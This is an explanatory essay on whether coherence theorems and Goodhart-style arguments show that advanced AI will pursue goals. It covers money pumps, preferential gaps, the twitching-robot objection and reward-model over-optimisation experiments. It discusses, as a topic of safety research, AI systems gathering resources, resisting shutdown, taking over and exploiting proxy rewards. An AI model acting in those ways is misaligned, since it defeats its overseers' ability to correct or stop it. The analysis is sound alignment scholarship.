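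Some critics thought Thornley was making too much of an omitted condition. One said that nobody lists every condition when putting a theorem into English, and that it is unfair to accuse people of error for leaving one out. Both sides agreed that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if it has complete, transitive preferences and doesn't pursue dominated strategies. The open question is why anyone should expect an advanced AI system to have complete preferences.

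### Preferential gaps

An intuitive argument that preferences are complete is that an agent offered two options has to do something, and if it prefers neither, it is presumably indifferent between them.

Thornley answers that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. This is a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one option. Completeness rules out such gaps.

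A gap needn't involve any confusion. One of Thornley's examples is an agent that rates careers on love and on money but has no precise exchange rate between the two. It prefers one career to another only if the first scores higher at both ends of a range of weightings. Call a well-paid accounting job A, the same job with slightly lower pay A-minus, and a musician's career B:

| Option | Love score | Money score | Total with love at 0.4, money at 0.6 | Total with love at 0.6, money at 0.4 |
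|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A-minus | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A scores higher than A-minus on both weightings, so the agent prefers A. B scores higher than both accounting jobs on one weighting and lower on the other, so the agent has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

These preferences should make the agent exploitable. It starts with A, and someone offers to swap A for B. If it accepts, they then offer to swap B for A-minus. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both. That would be a dominated strategy, because the agent would end up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

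However, the agent might just as well refuse one of the swaps. In the cyclic pump it preferred to make every trade, whereas here its preferences merely allow the swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then refuse A-minus, which is worse than A, and keep B. Refusing the second swap is consistent with its preferences, because it had no preference between B and A-minus.

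Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, and that it never has to act against a preference to follow it. The result depends on three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can reason backwards, predicting its later choices and taking them into account now.

To prove this, suppose the agent turns down X and moves on to a choice between Y and Z. Because it looks ahead, it moves on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. The rule could force the agent to act against a preference only if the agent prefers Y to Z and the rule forbids Y for being worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so the agent would not have moved on. The same reasoning applies to trees with more outcomes.

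An agent that can't foresee the offers it will get may still end up with A-minus. Thornley says we should blame its lack of knowledge or its poor reasoning, not its preferences. That is a fair defence of the preferences, but real agents seldom know every offer they will get, so they could still be exploited.

The gap also weakens the case for the other axioms. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for independence in the form the theorem needs, and for continuity assume completeness, though his money pumps against cycles and against the lottery-ticket preferences do not. So if Thornley is right, some inconsistencies still make an agent exploitable, but an agent can avoid them without maximising expected utility.

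### Can an exploiter use the gaps?

One critic replied in the online discussion of Thornley's essay that an exploiter can use any gap in an agent's preferences to complete a cycle. If the agent has no preference between two goods, it has no reason to refuse a swap in either direction, so the exploiter can choose whichever direction helps. The critic said that combining this argument with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem after all.

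Thornley pointed out that the penny-a-trade money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, whereas the theorem requires full transitivity. An agent that follows his rule also has a reason to refuse the swap that would complete the pump, because the swap would leave it with something worse than an option it had already turned down.

The critic then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, arguing that nobody can exploit a rock because it has no preferences, but that this is hardly a counterexample to a theorem about agents. The critic asked for an example of a powerful system that steers the future, doesn't maximise expected utility and doesn't pursue dominated strategies. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He then asked the critic to imagine an agent as powerful as they liked with a gap between A and B. That example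 is enough to show that the theorem doesn't apply to every powerful agent, but not that anyone will build such an agent, and Thornley had no working example.

Another participant suggested that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it precisely, will probably get something very close to an expected utility maximiser. Thornley conceded that this could well be right. He was arguing against the claim that an agent that starts out as something else will later become a maximiser because of money pumps.

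John Wentworth changed his mind in the opposite direction. His essay *Why Subagents?* argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid exploitation without maximising a utility function. His example was an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and anchovy when it has anchovy, so it never trades. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the claim and argued that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

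We can picture the pizza agent as a committee of two, a mushroom-lover and an anchovy-lover, each with a veto. Suppose it has a plain mushroom pizza. Someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and would then swap the anchovy for a better mushroom pizza. The mushroom-lover vetoes the first swap, so the agent misses out on the better pizza. The members would gain by agreeing in advance to let some trades through. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make such commitments, which fill in the missing preferences.

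A commitment can involve chance, which lets the agent improve the result without making either member worse off. Suppose the agent keeps the plain mushroom pizza half the time, and otherwise moves on and picks at random between anchovy and the better mushroom. It ends up with plain mushroom 50 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. If it instead commits to always moving on and then taking anchovy with a probability of one in four, the chance of anchovy stays at 25 per cent, and the agent gets the better mushroom pizza whenever it would have had the plain one.

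Thornley objects that this assumes an agent that looks only at the current offer and refuses it if any member is opposed. He agrees that such an agent pursues dominated strategies. But an agent that looks ahead can see that moving on leads to anchovy or to the better mushroom, neither of which is worse than what it has and one of which is better. It has no reason to keep the plain pizza, so it gains nothing from the commitment. A participant who had worked out a version of the commitment argument later accepted that it succeeds only if the agent sometimes keeps the plain pizza.

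The same participant also worried that an agent with gaps that follows Thornley's rule might be indistinguishable from a maximiser. Thornley described an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses an improved B. He said that an agent with complete preferences that was willing to swap both ways would be indifferent between A and B, and so would take the improved B. The participant replied that a maximiser that liked A best might have taken a roundabout route to it. That is true of any single series of trades, but the difference shows over many separate choices, because an agent with gaps can choose A over A-minus every time and still choose either way between B and either A or A-minus.

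Thornley thinks designers could use preferential gaps to build AI systems that people can shut down. An agent with a gap between two outcomes can refuse to give up anything to make one of them more likely. An expected utility maximiser would refuse only if it were exactly indifferent between them, and making either outcome slightly better or worse would end that indifference.

### What reason requires and what will happen

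Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for completeness, in which the agent doesn't merely risk a loss but has to accept one. The agent starts with A and has a gap between A and B that small charges don't close. Again, accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all of them leaves the agent with A for free. The offers come in this order:

1. Keep A and pay a dollar.
2. Keep A and pay two dollars.
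3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay a dollar.

Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent avoids any course that might leave it with something worse than an alternative would and can't leave it with anything better. At the last offer the agent has no preference, so it might pay a dollar for B. Refusing B when it was free therefore risks paying for it later, with no possible benefit, so the agent would accept the free swap. At the offer before the free swap, it would be choosing between B and A minus two dollars, and might choose either. The agent therefore pays one dollar at the start, because refusing could lead to paying two and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A minus a dollar.

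Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent following it won't pay two dollars for A after refusing to pay one, or pay for B after refusing it for free. Knowing this about itself, the agent can refuse the first offer, because at worst it ends up with B, which it doesn't consider worse than A minus a dollar.

Gustafsson anticipates this sort of reply. He assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still get. By the last offer, the agent can no longer get B for free, and refusing to pay for B because it used to be free would be like refusing to buy a train ticket because it was cheaper yesterday. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if reason required agents to stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to deviate from it. But he can't see what would be irrational about deviating in such cases.

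If Gustafsson is right about that, reason doesn't require an agent to obey Thornley's rule. But the coherence argument is a prediction about AI systems, and an agent can follow a rule that reason doesn't require. Thornley gives two reasons to expect an advanced agent with incomplete preferences to follow this one: it never makes the agent act against its preferences, and it keeps the agent from being exploited. Gustafsson's argument doesn't count against either reason. He would conclude that the agent's preferences are irrational even though it never loses money.

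Gustafsson says that his argument against cyclic preferences isn't meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. He assumes that if preferences would lead to irrational choices in even one possible situation, however unlikely, they are irrational in every situation. This makes sense if the subject is rationality, since whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. But the coherence argument depends heavily on how often an AI system will meet an exploiter. If it never does, money pumps give neither the system nor its developers a reason to change its preferences.

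### How strong is the pressure on an AI system?

In a peer-reviewed analysis of the coherence argument, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would lead an AI system to satisfy the axioms. He splits the argument into three claims and rejects all three. The claims are that a money pump supports each axiom, that highly capable AI systems will avoid exploitation, and that it would be informative to learn that these systems act as if they maximised expected utility.

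Bales rests his first objection on continuity rather than completeness. He suspects, against Thornley, that there is a good enough argument for completeness when the aim is to model how AI systems behave. For continuity, even Gustafsson has only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to avoid a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on. This looks odd, but each penny removes a risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss. An AI system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, to use Bales's example, would behave like this, and it isn't clear that training or competition would stop it.

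Bales gives more weight to the claim that capable systems will avoid exploitation. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, the most competent systems survive, and AI may help to improve later systems. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all of this should make systems less exploitable. Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it will remove exploitability entirely.

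Some successful organisations are exploitable in this sense. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies keep voting despite fierce competition, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One possible explanation is that more intelligent creatures draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent. If so, making AI systems more intelligent could make their preferences harder to keep consistent.

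He then weighs the benefits of being immune to money pumps against the drawbacks. To run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. Even then, consistent preferences protect the system only from this one method of exploitation. Fraudsters can still deceive an expected utility maximiser, investors can profit from knowing more than it does, and states can coerce it with threats.

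However, effort spent making a system's preferences consistent can't be spent on anything else, such as teaching it about financial markets. Exact maximisation also takes computation. A system can reduce the amount by describing the world in less detail, but not by merely acting *as if* it maximised, since it must still solve the same problem somehow.

The last drawback Bales describes arises when one AI system builds another. Suppose the builder has our original cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. To give its successor consistent preferences, it must drop at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will spend resources replacing C with A, which the builder considers a change for the worse. So a system with cyclic preferences may have a reason, given those preferences, not to remove the cycle. This is a problem for Omohundro's argument, which relies on systems removing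 their own irrationalities.

None of these considerations has been quantified, so the conclusion that the costs outweigh the benefits is a tentative judgement. The voting example is also weaker than it may seem, because a board that cycled through the same decisions every week would soon do something about it. Bales's conclusion is consistent with this. He expects AI systems to face pressure to come closer to avoiding exploitation than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they meet often and where exploitation is a real danger. How close they come is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure the preferences of language models to find out.

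He also thinks expected utility theory can still be useful as one model among several, alongside game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness. Its users can keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as they remember it is an assumption, or drop it and accept a model that rules out less.

His remaining objection would hold even if a flawless money-pump argument supported every axiom. With no limits on the utility function, even the agent that paid three pennies to get back to where it started counts as a maximiser, if its utilities for A, B and C change over time. Learning that an AI system maximises a utility function therefore doesn't tell us what it will do unless we also know which utility functions it might have.

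## Does maximising expected utility amount to pursuing a goal?

Even if the coherence argument works, and every sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it maximised expected utility, it doesn't follow that these systems will pursue goals. The definition of a maximiser used so far assumes that the utility function assigns value to results in the world. The axioms don't require this, because they constrain only how an agent's preferences fit together, not what those preferences are about.

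AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah based an objection on this gap in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He separates two reasons for expecting goal-directed AI. The first is that we can infer goals from intelligence alone, and the second is that people are particularly likely to build systems that have them. He objects only to the first.

### The twitching robot

Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. A short program jerks its limbs about, and nothing inside it represents an outcome or predicts one. Let $h^*$ be the complete history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches that it does make, and define a utility function over histories:

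$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h=h^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot's behaviour brings about $h^*$, which has utility 1. No other behaviour could do better, because $U$ never exceeds 1. So the robot maximises $U$. If its motor burns out on Thursday, then $h^*$ includes the burnt-out motor and still has utility 1.

This version assumes a world without chance. Shah's own version scores each action: $U(h,a)=1$ if the robot's policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 if not. Over a hundred steps the robot scores 100 however the world turns out, and every departure from the policy loses a point. (If a departure could keep the robot running for longer, it might pay for itself in later points. To prevent that, we can let the function pay nothing after the first departure.)

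None of this means that the robot wants to twitch. If it wanted to twitch as much as possible, it would have a reason to protect its power supply, and if it were also clever, it might be dangerous. It has no such reason, because its actual behaviour already gets the top score under $U$.

People can look just as odd from outside. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines someone who wants a few days in Paris, and so pays to fly there and then pays to fly home. If the airline ignored the stay in Paris, it could claim to have run a money pump, since its customer has bought two tickets and is back where they started.

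If preferences can be about anything, saying that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. Shah points out that when outcomes don't involve chance, the axioms require only a transitive ranking of outcomes, and an observer can always supply one by ranking what the agent did above what it didn't do. It would be very strange if such a ranking were enough to show that an AI system will try to take over the world.

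The example doesn't depend on the robot being stupid, since we could put an excellent model of the world inside it and leave the model disconnected from its limbs. Nobody would pay for such a machine, but that concerns what people choose to build, which is a separate reason that Shah wasn't attacking. Richard Ngo reviewed the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and found Shah broadly correct, although he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it look.

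### Letting only results count

The obvious repair is to put the restriction back. John Wentworth and David Lorell do this in *a simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Their agent moves step by step through a world without chance, and only the state of the world at a final time $T$ has any value. An earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it:

$$V(s,t)=\max_{s'}V(s',t+1)$$

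where $s'$ ranges over the states that the agent can reach in one step from $s$.

If only the final state matters, some behaviour is inconsistent with preferring one outcome to another. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and both give access to prize rooms A and B. An agent goes to A when it enters by the front and to B when it enters by the side. The first choice implies that A is at least as good as B, and the second that B is at least as good as A, so the agent can't prefer either room. It can still be indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between all final states can do anything, so the theorem restricts behaviour only if the agent prefers some final states to others. Utility must also not depend on how the agent reached the final state. If walking straight ahead earns three points, and A is straight ahead from the front door while B is straight ahead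 from the side door, the same behaviour maximises utility.

The restriction also affects instrumental goals. Suppose an agent enters either an empty room or a workshop, and then presses one of three buttons. In the workshop the buttons produce a chair, a table or a bed, and in the empty room they do nothing. Three of the four possible results are in the workshop, so if we assign utilities to results at random, the workshop is the better choice three times out of four. Most random preferences about results therefore favour keeping options open. But if we assign utilities at random to sequences of actions instead, each room is the better choice half the time, because three sequences begin with each room. Preferences about its own actions give the agent no general reason to keep its options open, and so no general reason to gather resources or stay switched on.

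So this repair adds a lot, and it also depends on how we describe states of the world. If a state includes every physical detail, it will usually contain traces of how it came about, down to the motion of the air that the robot's arm disturbed. A utility function over such detailed final states can then reward a particular history of twitches. To exclude this, we have to describe states coarsely, by features such as who has the money or whether the house is tidy, and somebody has to choose the features. The restriction can also exclude some real goals. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot will not be satisfied if a helicopter puts her down there, though the final state is much the same.

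The axioms don't support any of this. In discussion of *a simple toy coherence theorem*, one participant argued that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it maximised a utility function over things far away. That may well be right, but it applies only to systems that already make long-term plans. Another participant objected that assigning utilities to outcomes already assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to establish.

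The way developers train AI better supports the idea that it will pursue goals. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to earn more reward, and developers often give the reward for results, such as a program that passes its tests. A policy that runs in circles wastes time and scores badly, so training tends to remove it, even though some imaginable utility function would rank running in circles highest. I think this is a good reason to expect many AI systems to act as though results matter to them, at least in situations like those they trained on.

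However, this support comes from a fact about developers, not from the axioms. Competition can provide similar support. Suppose a school class plays a pretend stock market, and nobody cares about finishing with the most play money because everyone wants the prices to show rude numbers. No one will take the easy profits, and the pranksters will run out of money. If a few pupils do want to win, they will soon be setting the prices. This happens only because play money buys influence over the game, and only if somebody in the class wanted play money to begin with.

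### Requiring a simple utility function

The function that rewards one exact history of the world looks contrived, so another repair is to allow only simple utility functions. Physical limits seem to favour this restriction. A robot that receives one of two signals at each of 300 steps could face $2^{300}$ (about $2\times10^{90}$) sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store a separate, arbitrary response to each sequence, so whatever controls a real robot must be far more compact.

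But a compact policy needn't have a goal. The twitching robot runs on a short program, and for any program there is a utility function barely longer than it, which runs the program and awards a point whenever the robot does what the program outputs. An agent that always takes whichever option is labelled "A" also maximises a very simple function, with one point for each A. Physical limits therefore imply only that the rule producing the behaviour is short, and a short rule can produce twitching as well as planning.

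Requiring the utility function to be simple helps more when we combine it with the previous repair. A simple utility function over coarse results, such as the number of houses built, will usually produce behaviour that anyone would call goal-directed. The same is probably true of a system that explicitly calculates with a utility function, since the function has to be short enough to write down. In both cases, though, we have already assumed that the system cares about something in the world, and the simplicity requirement only narrows down what that is.

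### Counting only the maximisers worth modelling

Ronny Fernandez proposed a different repair in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but thinks what matters is whether it is a good idea to model the object that way. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

He says the model can be useful in two ways. It can save effort, as it does when we predict a chess program, or it can give a shorter description. Suppose you had to send someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. One option is a program that prints "twitch" over and over. Another is a program that models the whole universe, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one that a specially made utility function ranks highest. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing extra, so the robot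 doesn't count as goal-directed. The choice of programming language affects such comparisons of length by at most a fixed amount.

This gets the robot right, and of the three repairs it is the easiest to check against particular systems. Shah replied that it also counts too many things as goal-directed. Many people with no technical training, including some of his relatives, predict their laptops best by treating them as pursuing a goal, but that gives them no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. The version based on program length avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the laptop's owner knows. But an animal such as a mouse counts as goal-directed under either version and is no threat to people. One participant in the discussion suggested that danger rises with the *power* of the optimiser in your best model of the system. That seems right, and it means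 that knowing whether a system is goal-directed is only part of what we would need to judge how dangerous it is.

It is also hard to tell whether a maximiser is the best model of an AI system that nobody has built yet. We would have to work out how the system would behave and compare that with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who could predict its behaviour could check directly whether it would deceive people, without making the comparison. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than humans to be best modelled as maximisers, or something close, but he left the argument for another occasion. The coherence theorems can't provide that argument, since they apply just as well to the systems his test excludes.

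### A force towards goals

Grace accepts that a system can be consistent without being goal-directed. But she objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while the question about AI is what is likely. Consistency may make some behaviours much more common even if it rules none out.

She also objects that a creature can look consistent without being consistent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars look the same to an observer, but the second couple have a reason to change something and will probably drive off sooner or later. A twitching creature might be like the second couple. If conflicting urges cause its twitches, and it can notice and resolve the conflict, it could stop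 twitching even though a utility function fits its past behaviour.

Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes they can't attend. Perhaps the program was aiming for exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it was aiming to get its user a good membership and save them money, and weighed these differently at each step, it has a reason to change.

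Grace describes three ways such reasons could have an effect. The system might revise its own preferences, its designers or training might revise them, or more consistent systems might outcompete less consistent ones. She expects the revised system to resemble the original, but with less conflict in it. A creature that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, with no fixed rate, is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. The revised system will also waste less. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing last month's work, and would achieve more by keeping any one of them. So Grace guesses that revision usually makes a system more goal-directed.

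Shah can accept nearly all of this, because he objected to inferring goals from intelligence alone, and Grace's argument concerns systems that already have something like preferences. Grace describes how weak goals could become stronger. If a system has no preferences, the force has nothing to act on, although the preferences of the system's makers might have a similar effect.

Internal preference is the weakest part of Grace's argument. If we infer preferences from behaviour, the twitching robot has them too, because its behaviour fits a utility function perfectly. We could instead look for preferences among the mechanisms that produce the behaviour, but Grace admits that it isn't clear which mechanisms count as preferences. Her analogy of the two couples is helpful partly because each partner is a person who already wants things.

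Even a system with real and conflicting preferences may stay as it is. AI Impacts lists conditions for a system to correct itself without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread over many preferences that it can't easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent. It might conclude instead that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade.
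- It is able to alter its own preferences.

### Four fruits

Meeting all of those conditions still doesn't guarantee progress. Grace gives the example of an entity with these preferences, where $\sim$ means that it is indifferent:

$$\text{apple}\succ\text{banana}\sim\text{orange}\succ\text{pear}\succ\text{apple}$$

An exploiter can start the entity off with an apple, then charge it a penny to swap the apple for a pear and another penny to swap the pear for an orange. The entity will then swap the orange for a banana for free and pay a third penny to get the apple back, leaving it with the same apple and three fewer pennies.

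Now suppose it notices something wrong with oranges and pears. Compared directly, oranges are better. But it likes pears more than apples, and apples more than bananas, which are as good as oranges, so by that route pears are better. It splits the difference by lowering the value of oranges until they are level with pears:

$$\text{apple}\succ\text{banana}\succ\text{orange}\sim\text{pear}\succ\text{apple}$$

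The conflict it noticed is gone, but lowering oranges has put them below bananas. The exploiter charges a penny for the pear, swaps it for an orange at no charge, then charges a penny for the banana and another for the apple. The loss is still three pennies, because the repair has only moved the point of indifference elsewhere in the cycle.

Other repairs do work, but they lead to different results. If the entity decides that it likes oranges more than bananas, it can keep its three strict preferences, and oranges become its favourite fruit. If it stays indifferent between those two, it can reverse one of the strict preferences instead. Preferring apples to pears makes apples its favourite, preferring pears to oranges makes pears its favourite, and preferring bananas to apples puts bananas and oranges joint first. All four rankings are consistent, so even if the entity were under strong pressure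 to be consistent, we couldn't predict what it would end up wanting.

Grace suspects that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, and she isn't sure the example is a good model of how real systems would change. But the example does show that a series of sensible-looking local corrections may not bring a system steadily closer to maximising anything.

### What someone would have to measure

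To predict the effect of this force, we would need to know how strong it is compared with whatever opposes it. A company won't retrain a model to remove an inconsistency that costs it a few pounds a year. Humans give us some reason to doubt that the force is strong. Many people have the pair of lottery preferences that violates independence, known as the Allais paradox, and Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made us consistent. She adds that this is weak evidence about AI, because engineers have made computers do in decades things that took evolution far longer, and because hypocrisy may have benefited our ancestors.

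We would also need to know both how fast the change happens and how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous. Suppose that inconsistent preferences spoil 20 per cent of a system's important choices, and that each new generation halves the figure. If systems become dangerous at 10 per cent, the next generation is dangerous, but if the threshold is 0.1 per cent, it takes eight generations. Grace argues that until someone investigates both, identifying a force that pushes systems towards goal-directedness doesn't tell us whether it will cause a disaster within any particular period.

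Any such measurement requires first deciding what the system's preferences can be about. Suppose a language model chooses the first of two options, then chooses the other when a researcher lists them in reverse order. Its choices look inconsistent, but they are consistent if it prefers whichever option is listed first. To call them inconsistent, the researcher has to assume that the model has no preference about position. That assumption is reasonable, but no coherence theorem can establish it.

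## What Goodhart-style arguments assume about goals

Unlike coherence arguments, which leave open what an agent's preferences are about, Goodhart-style arguments start with a particular target. They are predictions about what will happen to the thing somebody really wants when that person selects hard for high scores on a proxy for it.

*Optimisation pressure* is the strength of that selection. It can come from a system that plans how to get a high score, or from a training process. It can also come from an editor who asks for fifty headlines and prints the one a program expects to get the most clicks, even if the people who wrote the headlines didn't care about clicks. So we need to know where the optimisation pressure comes from before we can use a Goodhart-style argument to draw conclusions about goal-directed AI.

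### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that now go by his name:

- *Regressional.* A high score is partly luck. If an employer hires whoever did best on a test, that person is probably good at the job, but they probably also had a good day. Their work will tend to be a little worse than the score suggested.
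- *Extremal.* Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old link between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal.* Acting on the proxy changes its link with the goal. A company that uses past wind speeds to decide where to put windmills may build so many in one place that they slow the wind.
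- *Adversarial.* Somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras.

Nobody can avoid the regressional mechanism entirely, because selecting for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for errors that raise the score. The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only someone who sets a threshold and keeps whatever scores above it. The causal mechanism also requires someone to intervene in the world. Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goals, so the other three can operate on an AI system whether or not it has any goals.

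### How far to trust a high score

In the simplest regressional case, each option has a true value $V$, and the proxy adds some noise $X$, so the score is $U=V+X$. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, and that both average zero. The expected true value of an option with score $u$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

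If the noise has the same variance as the true value, the fraction is one half. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 points are expected to be noise. If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, the same option would have an expected true value of only 1.

An option that scores 8 has an expected value of 4, so whoever picks it will be disappointed. Picking the highest score is still the best choice, because under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected value. Optimising harder therefore never makes the expected outcome worse.

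This changes if the noise is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much less rare than in a normal distribution. The 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why. Normal distributions thin out very quickly: of the values that are at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. The least unlikely way to get a very high total is therefore to have a fairly large amount of both true value and noise. With heavy tails, it is less unlikely for one of the two to be enormous while the other is ordinary. If the noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the enormous part is nearly always noise. As the threshold $t$ rises, the expected true value goes up at first and then sinks back to the average for all options:

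$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

The essay calls this outcome catastrophic because selection has achieved nothing. One reader objected that ending up back where we started isn't very bad. Another doubted that errors are independent of true value in the cases people worry about. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more imitation faces than people. This is an example of the extremal mechanism, because the error is small in ordinary conditions and enormous in the conditions that strong optimisation would produce.

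Results about noise are also fragile. In an example from the discussion of the essay, measuring the best options more accurately makes the choice worse. True values have a variance of 1. The proxy measures very good and very bad options perfectly, but adds noise with a variance of 4 to options within one point of the average. An option that scores 10 is then almost certainly one of these middling options with a lucky error, so its expected value is below 1. If the proxy were equally noisy for every option, an option with that score would have an expected value of 2.

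### Overshooting without a goal

Developers of language models encounter Goodhart's law when they train on human preferences. Because people can't rate every answer, developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then select for answers it scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this selection can go before it makes the answers worse.

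Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had actually improved.

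They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers and a filter keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's usual ones, using a statistical quantity called the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For best-of-n, this is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two curves described the gold scores:

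$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation lowers it. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. It falls back to its starting level at $d=5$, which would take about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

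During best-of-n sampling, the language model has the same parameters whether it writes one answer or 60,000, and it gets no feedback about which answers the filter selects. All the optimisation pressure comes from a short program that compares scores. Even so, the gold score rises and then falls as n grows. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't show that the system producing the answers has a goal, let alone the goal of scoring well.

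A model trained by reinforcement learning might acquire such a goal, since training changes its internals, but the fall in the gold score isn't evidence that it has. Reinforcement learning had to move the answers further from the original model's than best-of-n did, both to improve them and to push them past the point where the gold score peaked. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

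The regressional mechanism can't explain the fall if the noise is normally distributed or bounded, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. A 6-billion-parameter language model exploited the proxy no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but they tested only those two sizes, and both are small.

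Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave them up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the improvement in the true reward has a ceiling:

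$$\text{improvement}\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in true reward, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The minimum means that extra optimisation helps only up to the ceiling that the data allows. More comparisons raise this ceiling very slowly. If $p$ is 1, doubling the ceiling that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion comparisons.

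In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a scaling law of this form explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that optimising a reward is much like picking the best of a series of random numbers using unreliable comparisons. This description fits the data without assuming that anything pursues a goal.

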